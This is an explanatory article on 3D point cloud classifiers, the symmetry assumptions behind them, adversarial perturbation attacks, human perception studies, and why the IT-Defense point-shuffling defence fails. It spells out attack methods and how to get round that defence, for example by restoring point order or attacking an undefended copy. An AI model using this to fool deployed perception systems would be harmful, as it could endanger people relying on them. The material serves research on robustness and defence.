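# Invariances of point clouds and the limits they set on imperceptible adversarial perturbation

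## Point clouds, classifiers and the changes that should not matter

A point cloud is a finite set of points in three-dimensional space, usually sampled from the surface of an object. A computer stores it as a table with N rows, one for each point, and 3 columns, one for each coordinate. The order of the rows is arbitrary.

Laser scanners (LiDAR) and depth cameras produce such tables directly. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi and Bajić (2023) say this is why point clouds are the preferred format in many safety-critical applications. They list self-driving cars, drones, robotics and healthcare among the uses of 3D data. Researchers also make point clouds by scattering points over the surface of a computer-aided design (CAD) model.

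A point cloud classifier takes the table and returns the kind of object, such as a chair or an airplane. People who build or attack such classifiers assume that four changes leave the correct answer unchanged: reordering the points, moving the object rigidly, sampling its surface more or less densely, and shifting the points slightly. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier without anyone noticing has to stay within these changes, and most defences rely on the same assumptions. Reorderings and rigid motions are symmetries in the strict mathematical sense, but resampling and small shifts preserve the answer only up to a certain size, which the mathematics does not determine.

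### ModelNet40

Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, ModelNet40. *3D ShapeNets* (2014) introduced its parent collection, ModelNet, which combined CAD models from 3D Warehouse, 261 other sites reached through a search engine, and an older Princeton collection. Crowd workers looked at thumbnails and judged whether each category label fitted. The researchers then checked the models by hand, removed stray floors and people, and discarded duplicates and crude models, which left 151,128 models in 660 categories. *Volumetric and Multi-View CNNs for Object Classification on 3D Data* (2016) reports that ModelNet had 127,915 models in 662 categories and describes ModelNet40 as a well-annotated subset of 12,311 models in 40 categories.

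The usual split is 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing. Experimenters typically place 1,024 points on each model, spread evenly by surface area, and scale the result to fit a ball of radius 1, so a shift of 0.02 is a fiftieth of that radius. The clouds have no sensor noise and include the far side of each object, and most objects stand the way they would in a room.

### PointNet

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, designed the network that many later attackers took as their target. Its core has three steps. A small neural network, the same one for every point, turns the three coordinates of a point into a longer list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the published design. The next step takes the maximum over all points, separately for each of the 1,024 numbers, so that a cloud of any size ends up as a single list. A last network turns that list into a score for each class.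 In symbols,

$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_N\}) = \gamma\Big(\max_{i}\, h(x_i)\Big),$$

where $h$ is the network for single points and $\gamma$ the classifier at the end.

Suppose $h$ gave only two numbers per point, and three points received (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3). The coordinate-wise maximum is (0.7, 0.9) regardless of the order of the points. The third point supplies neither number, so deleting it would not change the maximum. Qi and colleagues call the points that supply a maximum the critical points.

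They also tried other ways of handling the missing order on ModelNet40. An ordinary network that took the raw table reached an accuracy of 24.2%, and sorting the rows first raised this to 45.0%. A recurrent network, which processes the points one after another, reached 78.5%, an average over points 83.8%, and the maximum 87.1%. Sorting does poorly because no sorting rule is stable when the points move. For example, if the rows are sorted by first coordinate and two points have almost the same value, a tiny shift can swap their rows, and every later layer then receives a different table.

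The full PointNet also contains two small alignment networks. One predicts a matrix meant to bring the incoming cloud into a standard pose, and the other does the same for the numbers computed from each point. Adding both raised accuracy to 89.2%. PointNet's design guarantees that the order of the points does not affect its output, but its invariance to their orientation depends on training, which covered only rotations about the vertical axis and random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.02.

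### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

The vocabulary for all this comes from group theory. A group is a collection of transformations that contains the transformation "do nothing", in which any two members performed one after the other make another member, and in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. Write $g\cdot x$ for the result of applying the transformation $g$ to the input $x$. The orbit of $x$ is everything one can reach from it,

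$$\mathrm{Orb}(x) = \{\,g\cdot x : g \in G\,\}.$$

*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) defines a function $f$ as invariant if $f(g\cdot x) = f(x)$ for every $g$ and every $x$, so that $f$ has the same value on a whole orbit. It is equivariant if $f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$, so that the output changes along with the input. The first step of PointNet's core is equivariant, because reordering the input rows reorders its output lists in the same way. The maximum that follows does not depend on the order of the lists, so the network is invariant from that point on.

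Invariance can be a property of the task, meaning that a change leaves the true class the same, or of a network, meaning that the change leaves its output the same. A network's output may change when the true class does not, which an attacker can exploit, or stay the same when the true class changes. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) defines robustness in terms of the task's symmetries, not the model's.

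### Four assumptions of different kinds

Permutation is the easy case because the order of the points carries no information about the object. A cloud of 1,024 points can be ordered in 1,024! ways (a number with 2,640 digits), and every ordering describes the same set, so reordering the rows never changes the right answer. Permutations form a group, and taking a maximum, sum or average over the points makes a network exactly invariant to all of them.

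Rigid motions also form a group. A rotation or translation followed by another is again a rigid motion, and every rigid motion can be undone. They preserve all distances between points, and therefore the shape. Qi and colleagues require that rotating and translating all points together not change the category. But the category can depend on more than shape. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, an example Schuchardt and colleagues use to argue that the choice of symmetries has to depend on the task. It is also easy to include one transformation too many. Reflections preserve all distances but are not rigid motions, and *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives road signs as a case where a reflection could change the meaning.

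There is some evidence that pose helps to distinguish the classes of ModelNet40. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) measured how far the data in common benchmarks depart from symmetry, meaning how much more often objects appear in some poses than in others. Every benchmark departed strongly, but augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies, substantially reduced test accuracy only on ModelNet40. Orientation probably carries information about the class there, and augmentation removes it. This does not show that tipping a chair over changes its class. The test objects stand in the same poses as the training objects, so a network that uses pose as a clue gains accuracy on this test and might well lose it elsewhere.

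Where labels do differ within an orbit, an invariant network must make errors, because it gives every member the same label. Its best choice is the most common label in the orbit. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) gives a lower bound on the error. In the simplest case, the group is finite and all members of an orbit are equally likely. If a share $q$ of the orbit carries the most common label, the network errs on at least $1-q$ of it. For sixes and nines under half-turns, the orbit has two members with different labels, so $q$ is one half, and an invariant network cannot exceed 50% accuracy on them, however it is trained.

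Density change fails a more basic test, because *Geometric Deep Learning* requires a symmetry to be invertible, and removing points is not. Once half the points are gone, the rest don't determine where they were, so a program that fills the gaps has to guess. Halving a cloud of 1,024 points ten times leaves a single point, which cannot distinguish a chair from an airplane. So for any object, the assumption fails once enough points are removed.

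PointNet, at least, tolerates moderate changes in density fairly well. With half the points missing, its accuracy fell by 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how Qi and colleagues had sampled the cloud. In a companion test, the accuracy of VoxNet, a network that works on a grid of small cubes, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. Both networks were given equally incomplete objects, so the tolerance is largely due to PointNet rather than the objects. PointNet is also exactly invariant to adding exact copies of points already in the cloud, because it takes a maximum over the points and copies don't change the maximum, whereas they would shift an average towards the copied region.

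Jitter, the small independent shifting of points, fails in a different way. Shifting back undoes a shift, but two members performed in a row need not make another member, because two small shifts may add up to one too large to be a member. A long chain of small shifts can move the points anywhere. The unit ball is 2 wide, so if we pair the 1,024 points of a chair with the 1,024 points of an airplane in any way, no point is more than 2 from its partner. A hundred steps of at most 0.02 per point can therefore turn the chair into the airplane. If a shift of 0.02 never changed the class, the chair and the airplane would have to be in the same class.

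For this reason one cannot ask for exact invariance to small deformations alone. *Geometric Deep Learning* makes the point for smooth distortions of images and other signals, and it carries over to points. The weaker demand proposed there is stability:

$$\|f(\tau\cdot x) - f(x)\| \le C\, c(\tau)\, \|x\|.$$

Here $\tau$ is the deformation, $c(\tau)$ measures how far $\tau$ is from an exact symmetry (zero if $\tau$ is one), and $C$ is a constant. The output may change, but only in proportion to $c(\tau)$.

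A designer can therefore build invariance to permutations and rigid motions into a network. Invariance to all rigid motions may be too much, though, if some of them change an object's class. A network that gives the same answer to inputs of different classes has a fault that researchers call excessive invariance. Changes in density and jitter instead require a perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed under some distance measure, and someone has to choose both the measure and the limit.

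### How attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true class has not changed. Attackers rely on the four assumptions to justify the claim that the true class has not changed. They rarely ask people to label each altered cloud, and instead argue from the size or kind of the change that, for example, an altered chair is still a chair.

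An attacker can shift points, add them or drop them. The attacker wants one particular wrong class in a targeted attack and any wrong class in an untargeted one. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each coordinate. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the error the attacker wants.

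The basic white-box attacks come from work on images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, $y$ is the correct class and $\varepsilon$ the budget. Every coordinate goes up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$ (unless its gradient happens to be zero), so each point travels $\sqrt{3}$ times as far as that. In *Defense-PointNet* (2020), steps of this kind on the positions of the points were enough to make PointNet give wrong answers with high confidence, even when the shifts were slight.

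Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller length. If a step takes the cloud outside the budget, PGD moves it to the nearest position inside. Because PGD recomputes the gradient before each step, it can follow a curved path to an error that a single straight step would miss.

The third attack, C&W, takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, brought it to point clouds in this form:

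$$\min_{x'}\;\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big)^{+} + \lambda\, D(x,x').$$

$Z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, $t$ is the class the attacker wants, and the superscript plus replaces negative values by zero. The first term is zero once the target class has the highest score. The second term keeps the altered cloud close to the original, as measured by some distance $D$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the change becomes obvious, and if it is too large, the cloud barely changes and the attack fails. Xiang and colleagues searched for $\lambda$ in ten rounds of bisection and kept the smallest successful change.

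Later papers treat this as the beginning of the subject. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) credits Xiang's group and one other early team with adapting C&W and FGSM from images to point clouds. *APC* (2026) still lists PGD and C&W variants among shifting attacks, and says more recent methods focus on imperceptibility.

### Measuring the change

The choice of $D$ is less innocent than it looks. For images the habit is to subtract one table of numbers from the other and take the length of the result. For point clouds with the same number of rows this gives the row-by-row L2 distance,

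$$D_2(X,X') = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - x'_i\|^2}.$$

It needs to know which point became which, and it has no meaning once the attacker has added or dropped points. The two common alternatives look up the nearest neighbour of each point in the other cloud. The Chamfer distance averages the squared gaps, in both directions:

$$D_C(X,X') = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\min_{x'\in X'}\|x-x'\|^2 + \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x'\in X'}\min_{x\in X}\|x'-x\|^2.$$

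The Hausdorff distance takes the worst gap:

$$D_H(X,X') = \max\Big\{\max_{x\in X}\min_{x'\in X'}\|x-x'\|,\;\max_{x'\in X'}\min_{x\in X}\|x'-x\|\Big\}.$$

A cloud of only two points, one unit apart, is enough to show how the three disagree.

| Change to the two-point cloud | L2 | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two rows | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotate by a quarter-turn about the first point | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
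| Shift the second point outwards by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Delete the second point | undefined | 0.5 | 1 |

Swapping the rows doesn't change the object, but each row moves by one unit, so the L2 distance is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$. The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances, which compare nearest neighbours, are correctly zero. These two measures are invariant to permutation but not to rigid motion. After the quarter-turn, all three distances are large, although the two points are still one unit apart and the shape is unchanged.

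The effect grows with realistic numbers of points. If a thin rod of 1,024 evenly spaced points spans the unit ball and is given a quarter-turn about its middle, the Hausdorff distance is 1, the Chamfer distance about 0.67 and the L2 distance about 26. This rotation would count as a gross distortion under any ordinary attack budget, although it leaves the rod's shape unchanged. Schuchardt and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the distance only after aligning the two clouds as closely as possible.

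Published figures also need careful reading because the formulas vary. Xiang and colleagues square the Hausdorff distance and compute both nearest-neighbour measures in one direction only, from the altered cloud to the original. This is reasonable for attacks that only add points, and they forbid removing points anyway. The same formulas would give zero for an attack that deletes points, however much of the object it removed. Naderi and Bajić print a Hausdorff formula that goes in the opposite direction, from the original cloud to the altered one. Adding a single stray point far outside the object leaves this distance at zero, because every original point still has an exact match in the altered cloud.

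Another way to measure a change is to count points and ignore distance. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) measures a change by the number of points that an attacker has modified, added or deleted. Under this measure, moving one point a long way is a change of size 1, while jitter that moves every point slightly is the largest change possible without adding any points. No single measure seems to suit both density and jitter, so a claim that an attack is small applies only to the measure used.

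### The first attacks on 3D classifiers

Xiang and colleagues describe themselves as the first to study attacks on models that work directly on 3D objects. Earlier attacks on physical objects had relied on 2D images, and a concurrent study had tried existing methods on PointNet without much effect. Xiang and colleagues took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes of ModelNet40 and tried to get each object misclassified as each of the nine other classes. Shifting points succeeded in all 2,250 attacks.

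The shifts were small. The L2 distance averaged 0.30, and 0.47 for the hardest pair of classes. Over 1,024 points, an L2 distance of 0.30 is a typical shift of about 0.0095 per point, less than a hundredth of the ball's radius. The random jitter added in PointNet's training has a standard deviation of 0.02 in every coordinate, which gives an L2 distance of about 1.1, more than three times as much. A shift much shorter than this jitter can change the classifier's answer if it is in the right direction, so a perturbation budget large enough to cover ordinary jitter also allows attacks.

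Adding loose points near the surface also worked in every case. Adding compact clusters was harder. Attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time with one cluster, 98.2% with two and 99.3% with three. A single cluster measured 0.54 across on average, more than a quarter of the ball's diameter. The paper claimed only that a viewer might take the clusters for something harmless, not that nobody would see them. A further variant used miniature airplanes hovering around the object.

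All these figures are white-box results on one trained PointNet. Only 1.9% to 5.5% of the shifted clouds caused errors on other networks, including a PointNet of the same design trained from a different random start, so this subtle attack was tied closely to one set of weights. The three-cluster clouds, whose changes anybody could see, transferred better. Of these, 48.3% caused errors on the retrained PointNet, but only 8.9% did on its successor, PointNet++.

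The team relied on pictures to support their claim that the shifts were hard to see. They illustrated the attack with a bottle, because changes show up most on such a simple shape, and judged the altered bottle nearly indistinguishable from the original.

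## How people recognise sparse, noisy and inverted point clouds

Xiang and colleagues judged their altered bottle nearly indistinguishable from the original. This could mean that a human observer would not notice any alteration, or that the observer would still call the object a bottle. An adversarial example only has to keep the same class in the observer's eyes. For it to be imperceptible, the change must also go unnoticed, which is harder to achieve. People who cannot tell two clouds apart will normally give both the same name, but someone can easily see miniature airplanes hovering around a bottle and still call it a bottle.

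To test whether people notice a change, experimenters can show them the original and altered clouds and ask whether they differ. Testing whether the class has changed needs a separate experiment, in which people see a single cloud and say what it is.

### Fewer points, upside-down objects and coarser surfaces

Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026), in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, asked university students to name 70 objects from the ModelNet40 test set, seven from each of ten categories: airplane, bottle, bowl, chair, cup, lamp, person, piano, stool and table. The students saw each object for three seconds as a cloud of black dots turning about the vertical axis, then picked one of the ten names, so guessing would give 10% correct.

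In the first experiment, each cloud kept a random 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its 1,024 points. A group of 55 students saw the objects upright, and another 47 saw them upside down. Each student saw every object once, at a random density.

With upright objects, average accuracy stayed between 86% and 95%. At the lowest density, where about 205 points remained, it was 86.4% (95% confidence interval 83.5% to 89.2%). People therefore tolerate random thinning to a fifth of the points fairly well, but they still got about one answer in seven wrong at that density, so the result only partly supports the assumption about density over that range. If an attacker deleted four fifths of a cloud, people would also make some of the classifier's errors.

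Turning the objects upside down lowered people's accuracy, even though the shapes stayed the same, and the loss was larger when the points were sparse. People still did much better than guessing. The experiment tested only this one change of pose, so it doesn't show how well people would recognise a chair lying on its side.

In the second experiment, Fu and colleagues altered the surface of each cloud. They laid a grid of small cubes over it, kept the cubes that contained at least one point, and scattered new points over their faces. The result looks like a model built from toy bricks, which keeps the overall shape but loses the curves. Sixty new participants each named 40 of these objects. Their accuracy was 93.8% with the smallest cubes, 91.8% with cubes of side 0.05, 84.3% at 0.1 and 66.8% at 0.2.

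If these sizes are on the scale of the unit ball, the largest cubes are a tenth of the ball's diameter. With cubes of side 0.05, no new point is more than 0.087 (the diagonal of a cube) from an original one. Changes on roughly the scale of the jitter in PointNet's training, 0.02 in each coordinate, therefore seem to have little effect on what people call an object. This supports the assumption about jitter only indirectly, because the cubes line up neighbouring points on flat faces, whereas jitter moves every point independently and makes a surface look fuzzy.

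Participants in both experiments chose from only ten names. They would probably make more errors with all 40 classes, because some are easy to confuse, such as desks with tables and vases with cups.

### Two networks on the same clouds

Fu and colleagues gave the same clouds to two networks, both trained on ModelNet40, and compared their scores for the same ten categories. DGCNN describes each point by comparing it with its 20 nearest neighbours. At each new layer it chooses the neighbours again by how similar their descriptions are, so they may not be close together in space. Point Transformer uses the 16 nearest neighbours in space and gives some of them more weight than others, a mechanism called attention. It also downsamples the cloud, discarding three quarters of the points at each of four stages, from 1,024 to 256, 64, 16 and finally 4, so that each remaining point summarises a larger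 region of the object.

| Clouds | People | DGCNN | Point Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, 30% of points | 88.9% | 64.3% | between 87% and 94% |
| Upright, 20% of points | 86.4% | 48.6% | 87.1% |
| Upside down | lower than upright | lower than people | lower than people, mostly above DGCNN |
| Cubes of 0.01 | 93.8% | similar to people | similar to people |
| Cubes of 0.05 | 91.8% | similar to people | similar to people |
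| Cubes of 0.1 | 84.3% | 95.7% | gradual decline |
| Cubes of 0.2 | 66.8% | 74.3% | further decline |

On sparse upright clouds, Point Transformer did about as well as people, but DGCNN got more than half of the sparsest clouds wrong, even though both networks' training included clouds with up to 87.5% of their points missing. The networks also had trouble with upside-down objects, probably largely because their training included none, whereas people have often seen furniture tipped over.

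Point Transformer's errors also resembled people's more closely than DGCNN's did. In the first experiment, the correlation between a network's confusions (which wrong category it gave for which object) and people's was 0.75 for Point Transformer and 0.47 for DGCNN. In the second, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.25, respectively.

### Is downsampling the reason?

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to downsampling. They argue that a network that must summarise an object with fewer and fewer points learns to represent its overall shape, as they believe human vision does, and depends less on local surface detail.

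The evidence that downsampling helps networks recognise sparse clouds is good because it comes from both removing and adding downsampling. Removing it from Point Transformer greatly reduced accuracy on sparse clouds, whereas removing attention, or the point coordinates that the network otherwise receives at every layer, reduced accuracy only slightly. Adding downsampling to DGCNN raised its accuracy at 20% density from 48.6% to 82.9%.

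The wider claim, that DGCNN relies on local detail while people rely on overall shape, is less well supported. If so, the cubes should hurt DGCNN more than people because they destroy local detail, but DGCNN was more accurate than people at both of the larger cube sizes. Fu and colleagues stress DGCNN's sudden drop of 21 percentage points between cubes of 0.1 and 0.2, but people lost 17.5 points over the same step.

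A third experiment fits their account better. They cut point clouds of airplanes, cars, chairs, lamps and tables into parts, moved the parts to random places, and kept only the scrambled clouds that a given network still labelled as before. The 85 participants correctly named 97.5% of the intact objects, 70.0% of the scrambled clouds selected with DGCNN, and 75.2% of those selected with Point Transformer. Each network was also less accurate on the clouds selected with the other, where Point Transformer labelled 64% correctly and DGCNN 74%. DGCNN seems to tolerate more disorder among the parts.

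These scrambled clouds are also examples of excessive invariance, because the network's prediction stayed the same by construction while many people no longer recognised the object. Tables were the extreme case, with people recognising 95.4% of the intact ones but only 44.7% of those scrambled with DGCNN as the filter.

Across the conditions of all three experiments, human accuracy correlated at 0.62 with Point Transformer's accuracy and at 0.53 with DGCNN's. The earlier conference version, *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (Fu, Kellman and Lu, 2025), had no scrambled objects and gave correlations of 0.71 and 0.55, so adding the third experiment narrowed the gap between the models. The published p-values suggest that the later correlations are based on about 19 conditions. With so few, the gap is weak evidence that Point Transformer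 matches human accuracy more closely, although Fu and colleagues report it as highly significant.

A network without downsampling that stayed accurate on very sparse clouds would be evidence against this account, at least as a claim about what robustness requires. PointNet is an obvious candidate because it has no intermediate stages and tolerates the loss of half the points. However, DGCNN also copes with half the points, so the test would have to use only 20% or 30% of them. Fu and colleagues tried three more networks, and each correlated with people at about 0.63, but all three use downsampling. Downsampling also does not solve the problem of pose, since Point Transformer still fell short of people on upside-down objects.

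### Objects hidden in clutter

Adding stray points hides an object, and how well people recognise it then depends heavily on how they view the cloud. Gruchalla, Raghupathi and Brunhart-Lupo (2021), in *Structure Perception in 3D Point Clouds*, placed a rabbit, a teapot or a cow made of points inside a mass of irregular clumps. The clumps had a similar texture to the object, and their density varied so that the whole cloud looked like a featureless blob from every side.

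On a crowdsourcing site, 128 participants each answered 24 questions about which shape, if any, was hidden in a point cloud. The choices were dragon, bunny, cow, teapot or nothing. Some clouds rotated, some slid across the screen, some moved towards and away from the viewer, and some appeared as three still pictures from the front, top and side. The share of correct answers was as follows.

| Display | Rabbit | Teapot | Cow |
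|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating | 81% | 72% | 46% |
| Sliding across the screen | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Moving nearer and farther | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Three still pictures | 6% | 8% | 2% |

Most of the figures without rotation are far below the 20% expected from random guessing, because people who saw no shape usually answered "nothing". Rotation helps because it makes near and far points move differently on the screen, which lets viewers work out depth.

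The rabbit had the least clutter around it and the cow the most, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of clutter from that of shape. Participants had also seen all the shapes in practice questions and knew what to look for. The experiment added points around the object but did not move the object's own points, so it did not test the effect of jitter.

Gruchalla and colleagues did not test any machines, but *Visualizing Spatial Point Clouds* (Partovi and Iuricich, 2025), a survey of ways to display such data, cites their study as evidence that people recognise objects at noise levels far beyond what machines tolerate. The claim may still be true.

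This result matters for evidence that attacks are imperceptible. Printed pictures of altered clouds lack the motion that made the hidden objects visible, so a change that is hard to see in print might be obvious when the cloud rotates.

### Noticing a change

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PC-JND*, measured the just noticeable difference, the smallest distortion that people can detect. They believe theirs is the first such measurement for point clouds. The 68 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and could walk around two versions of an object placed side by side, one intact and one that had lost detail through compression. Participants had about ten seconds to say whether they saw a difference. The next comparison used stronger or weaker compression depending on the answer, until the search reached that person's threshold.

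Compression levels ran from 1 to 51, with 51 the worst. When compression affected only the points' positions, a quarter of the viewers noticed a difference at level 31 on average, and half did at level 34. The level at which a quarter noticed ranged from 23 to 39 across the 34 objects.

Fan and colleagues also give the geometric error at which a quarter of viewers noticed the compression, which is more useful to an attacker than the compression level. If they used the standard formula for that measure, the error for nearly all objects was between half a step and two steps on a grid with 1,023 steps along the object's longest side. When the object is scaled to fit the unit ball, two steps are at most about 0.004, less than half the typical shift in the attack by Xiang and colleagues.

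People would not necessarily notice those shifts. The virtual-reality clouds were coloured and had between 85,000 and 2.7 million points, packed so densely that they looked like solid surfaces, on which a small dent is visible. A ModelNet40 cloud of 1,024 points has wide gaps, and people may well miss a shift much smaller than those gaps. The comparison does show that a shift can be numerically small and still visible. Fan and colleagues did not ask people to identify the objects, but those who noticed a small dent in a pineapple presumably still recognised it as a pineapple.

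### What attackers offer as evidence

Like Xiang's group, some later attackers argue from pictures and geometry. In *Hide in Thicket*, Lou, Jia and colleagues bend an object's surface where its curvature already varies a lot. They argue that people know what a smooth surface should look like but cannot tell whether somebody has tampered with a complicated one. They call this an intuition and, in the main paper, support it with pictures and three geometric measures rather than a test on observers.

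Lou and colleagues' intuition is plausible, but it assumes a viewer who doesn't know the exact original shape and can only judge whether the altered one looks natural. In the headset experiment, Fan and colleagues showed the original next to the altered version, which makes differences much easier to find. An attack could go unnoticed in the first situation but not in the second, so researchers who claim imperceptibility ought to specify which viewer they mean. The variation between objects in the headset experiment would fit the idea that changes are harder to see on some surfaces than on others, but Fan and colleagues did not compare their thresholds with the complexity of the surface.

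Lou and colleagues also suggest that changes to point clouds are easy to see because there is no colour to conceal them. The headset data offer little support for this explanation. Colour distortions were harder to see on more colourful objects, but colourfulness had no clear relation to how visible shape distortions were.

### Random changes and chosen ones

None of these experimenters showed people an adversarial cloud. They thinned clouds at random, rebuilt surfaces on a regular grid, added clutter without regard to any classifier, or applied ordinary compression. Only the scrambled objects were selected using a network, and that filter kept clouds for which the network's output stayed the same, whereas an attacker looks for clouds that change it.

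The order of the points doesn't need to be tested on people, because the displayed cloud looks the same in any order. The human results for density and small distortions of the surface are averages over random or regular changes, and recognition can be much worse for particular changes than on average. For example, randomly thinning a cup to 205 points leaves some points on every large part. An attacker who deleted only the handle would remove far fewer points, but might leave something that people call a bowl.

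## Shuffling the order of points as a defence

PointNet's output does not depend on the order of the points. In *The art of defense*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to use this invariance to defend against attacks. Their method, IT-Defense ("invariant transformations defense"), randomly reorders the points of every incoming cloud before the network classifies it. This takes one extra line of code and no retraining. Predictions on unaltered clouds stay the same, so PointNet's accuracy on unaltered ModelNet40 clouds remains 88.49%.

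IT-Defense is meant to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples, not to help the network classify examples that already exist. At each step of an iterative attack, the rows of the gradient come back in the shuffled order, so the attacker moves the wrong points. Zhang and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker, who has the network but doesn't know what is done to the input beforehand.

### Results on ModelNet40

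Zhang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. The table gives attack success rates in percent, without and then with IT-Defense.

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 98.87 → 0.49 | 92.63 → 1.27 | 78.65 → 1.03 |
| Iterative FGSM, gradients averaged over 10 random orders | 98.87 → 0.20 | 92.63 → 0.23 | 78.65 → 0.32 |
| PGD | 98.78 → 0.93 | 93.40 → 1.99 | 78.00 → 1.80 |
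| Shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues | 100 → 0.20 | 100 → 0.61 | 100 → 0.36 |
| GeoA3 | 100 → 32.00 | not tested | not tested |

Most of these attacks succeed hardly more often than no attack would. PointNet mislabels 11.5% of the unaltered clouds. If each of the 39 wrong classes is equally likely to be the target, PointNet would assign about 0.3% of the clouds to the target class without any attack.

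Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack that uses gradients to find and delete the 200 most important points. It reduced PointNet's accuracy to 40.24% without IT-Defense, but only to 88.02% with it. Deleting 200 points at random should have roughly the same effect, since PointNet loses only a few percentage points of accuracy when half the points are missing. So the attacks seem to fail because the gradient directs them to the wrong rows, as Zhang and colleagues argue.

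The exception is GeoA3, an attack designed to keep the object's surface looking natural, which still succeeded 32% of the time. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why.

### The gradient of a shuffled cloud

Whether this is real protection depends on how hard it is to put the gradient back in order. Write $Px$ for the cloud $x$ with its rows reordered by $P$. An invariant network satisfies $f(Px) = f(x)$ for every $P$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

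$$P^{\top}\,(\nabla f)(Px) = \nabla f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad (\nabla f)(Px) = P\,\nabla f(x).$$

Here $P^{\top}$ is the reordering that undoes $P$. The gradient at the shuffled cloud is therefore the original gradient with its rows shuffled in the same way, so each point keeps the same gradient. The gradient of a permutation-invariant function is thus permutation-equivariant. The same holds for the attacker's loss, because the loss depends on the cloud only through the network's output.

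For example, suppose $f$ returns the larger of two numbers, the input is (1, 3), and an attacker wants to lower the output with a step of 0.5. The gradient is (0, 1), because only the second number affects the maximum. Shuffling the input to (3, 1) changes the gradient to (1, 0).

| Gradient the attacker uses on (1, 3) | Result | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), from the original input | (1, 2.5) | 2.5 |
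| (1, 0), from the shuffled input, order not restored | (0.5, 3) | 3 |
| (0, 1), from the shuffled input, order restored | (1, 2.5) | 2.5 |

An attacker can get the exact gradient by restoring the original order of the points. If the attacker forgets this step, the attack minimizes the wrong quantity and fails.

The grey-box attacker has the network and can get the exact gradient by running it without the shuffle. An attacker who keeps the shuffle can easily restore the order by recording it or by matching the points of the two clouds by their coordinates. Software for training networks would normally restore the order automatically, because reordering rows is a differentiable operation. The published PyTorch-style pseudocode prevents this by overwriting the stored coordinates in a way that PyTorch's automatic differentiation does not record. The results therefore depend on a detail of the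 code that any attacker can change.

A simpler objection, which doesn't involve gradients, is that the shuffled classifier is the same function as the original, since $f(Px) = f(x)$. If PointNet classifies an altered chair as an airplane, PointNet with IT-Defense does too, whatever the order of the points. An attacker can run iterative FGSM on an undefended copy of the network, succeed on 98.87% of the clouds, and submit the results to the defended network with the same success.

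Zhang and colleagues concede in their conclusion that adversarial examples made on the original model transfer well to IT-Defense, and describe this as a remaining threat from black-box attacks. The problem is worse than "transfer" suggests. IT-Defense computes the same function as the original model, so every example that fools the original must also fool IT-Defense. Transfer usually means fooling a different network, which is uncertain (few of the subtle examples made by Xiang and colleagues did so).

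### Averaging over random orders

Zhang and colleagues knew that random defences had failed before and tested theirs against the standard countermeasure, expectation over transformation (EOT). An attacker using EOT draws several random transformations $T_1,\dots,T_m$ and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x\, f(T_j x).$$

The derivative in this formula is with respect to $x$, the cloud before the transformation, so for a shuffle each term is $P_j^{\top}(\nabla f)(P_jx)$, which equals $\nabla f(x)$. Because the terms are identical, extra draws add no information, and the attack should succeed exactly as often as on the undefended network. For PointNet that would be 98.87%, but the reported rate is 0.20%.

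The low figure makes sense if the test averaged derivatives with respect to the shuffled clouds and never restored the order. In the example with two numbers, the unrestored gradients are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and their average is (0.5, 0.5), which no longer shows which number matters. For a point cloud, averaging over all orders would move every point by the same amount in the same direction, so the attacker could only shift the whole object. Averaging over ten orders gives a noisy approximation of this. More averaging removes more information about which points matter, which may be why the averaged attack did even worse than the plain one.

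Zhang and colleagues also consider another standard countermeasure, in which the attacker replaces a transformation that has no usable derivative with a similar one that does. They rule it out because no differentiable function can stand in for a random reordering. But the replacement only has to give the same network output, and leaving the points in their original order does this exactly.

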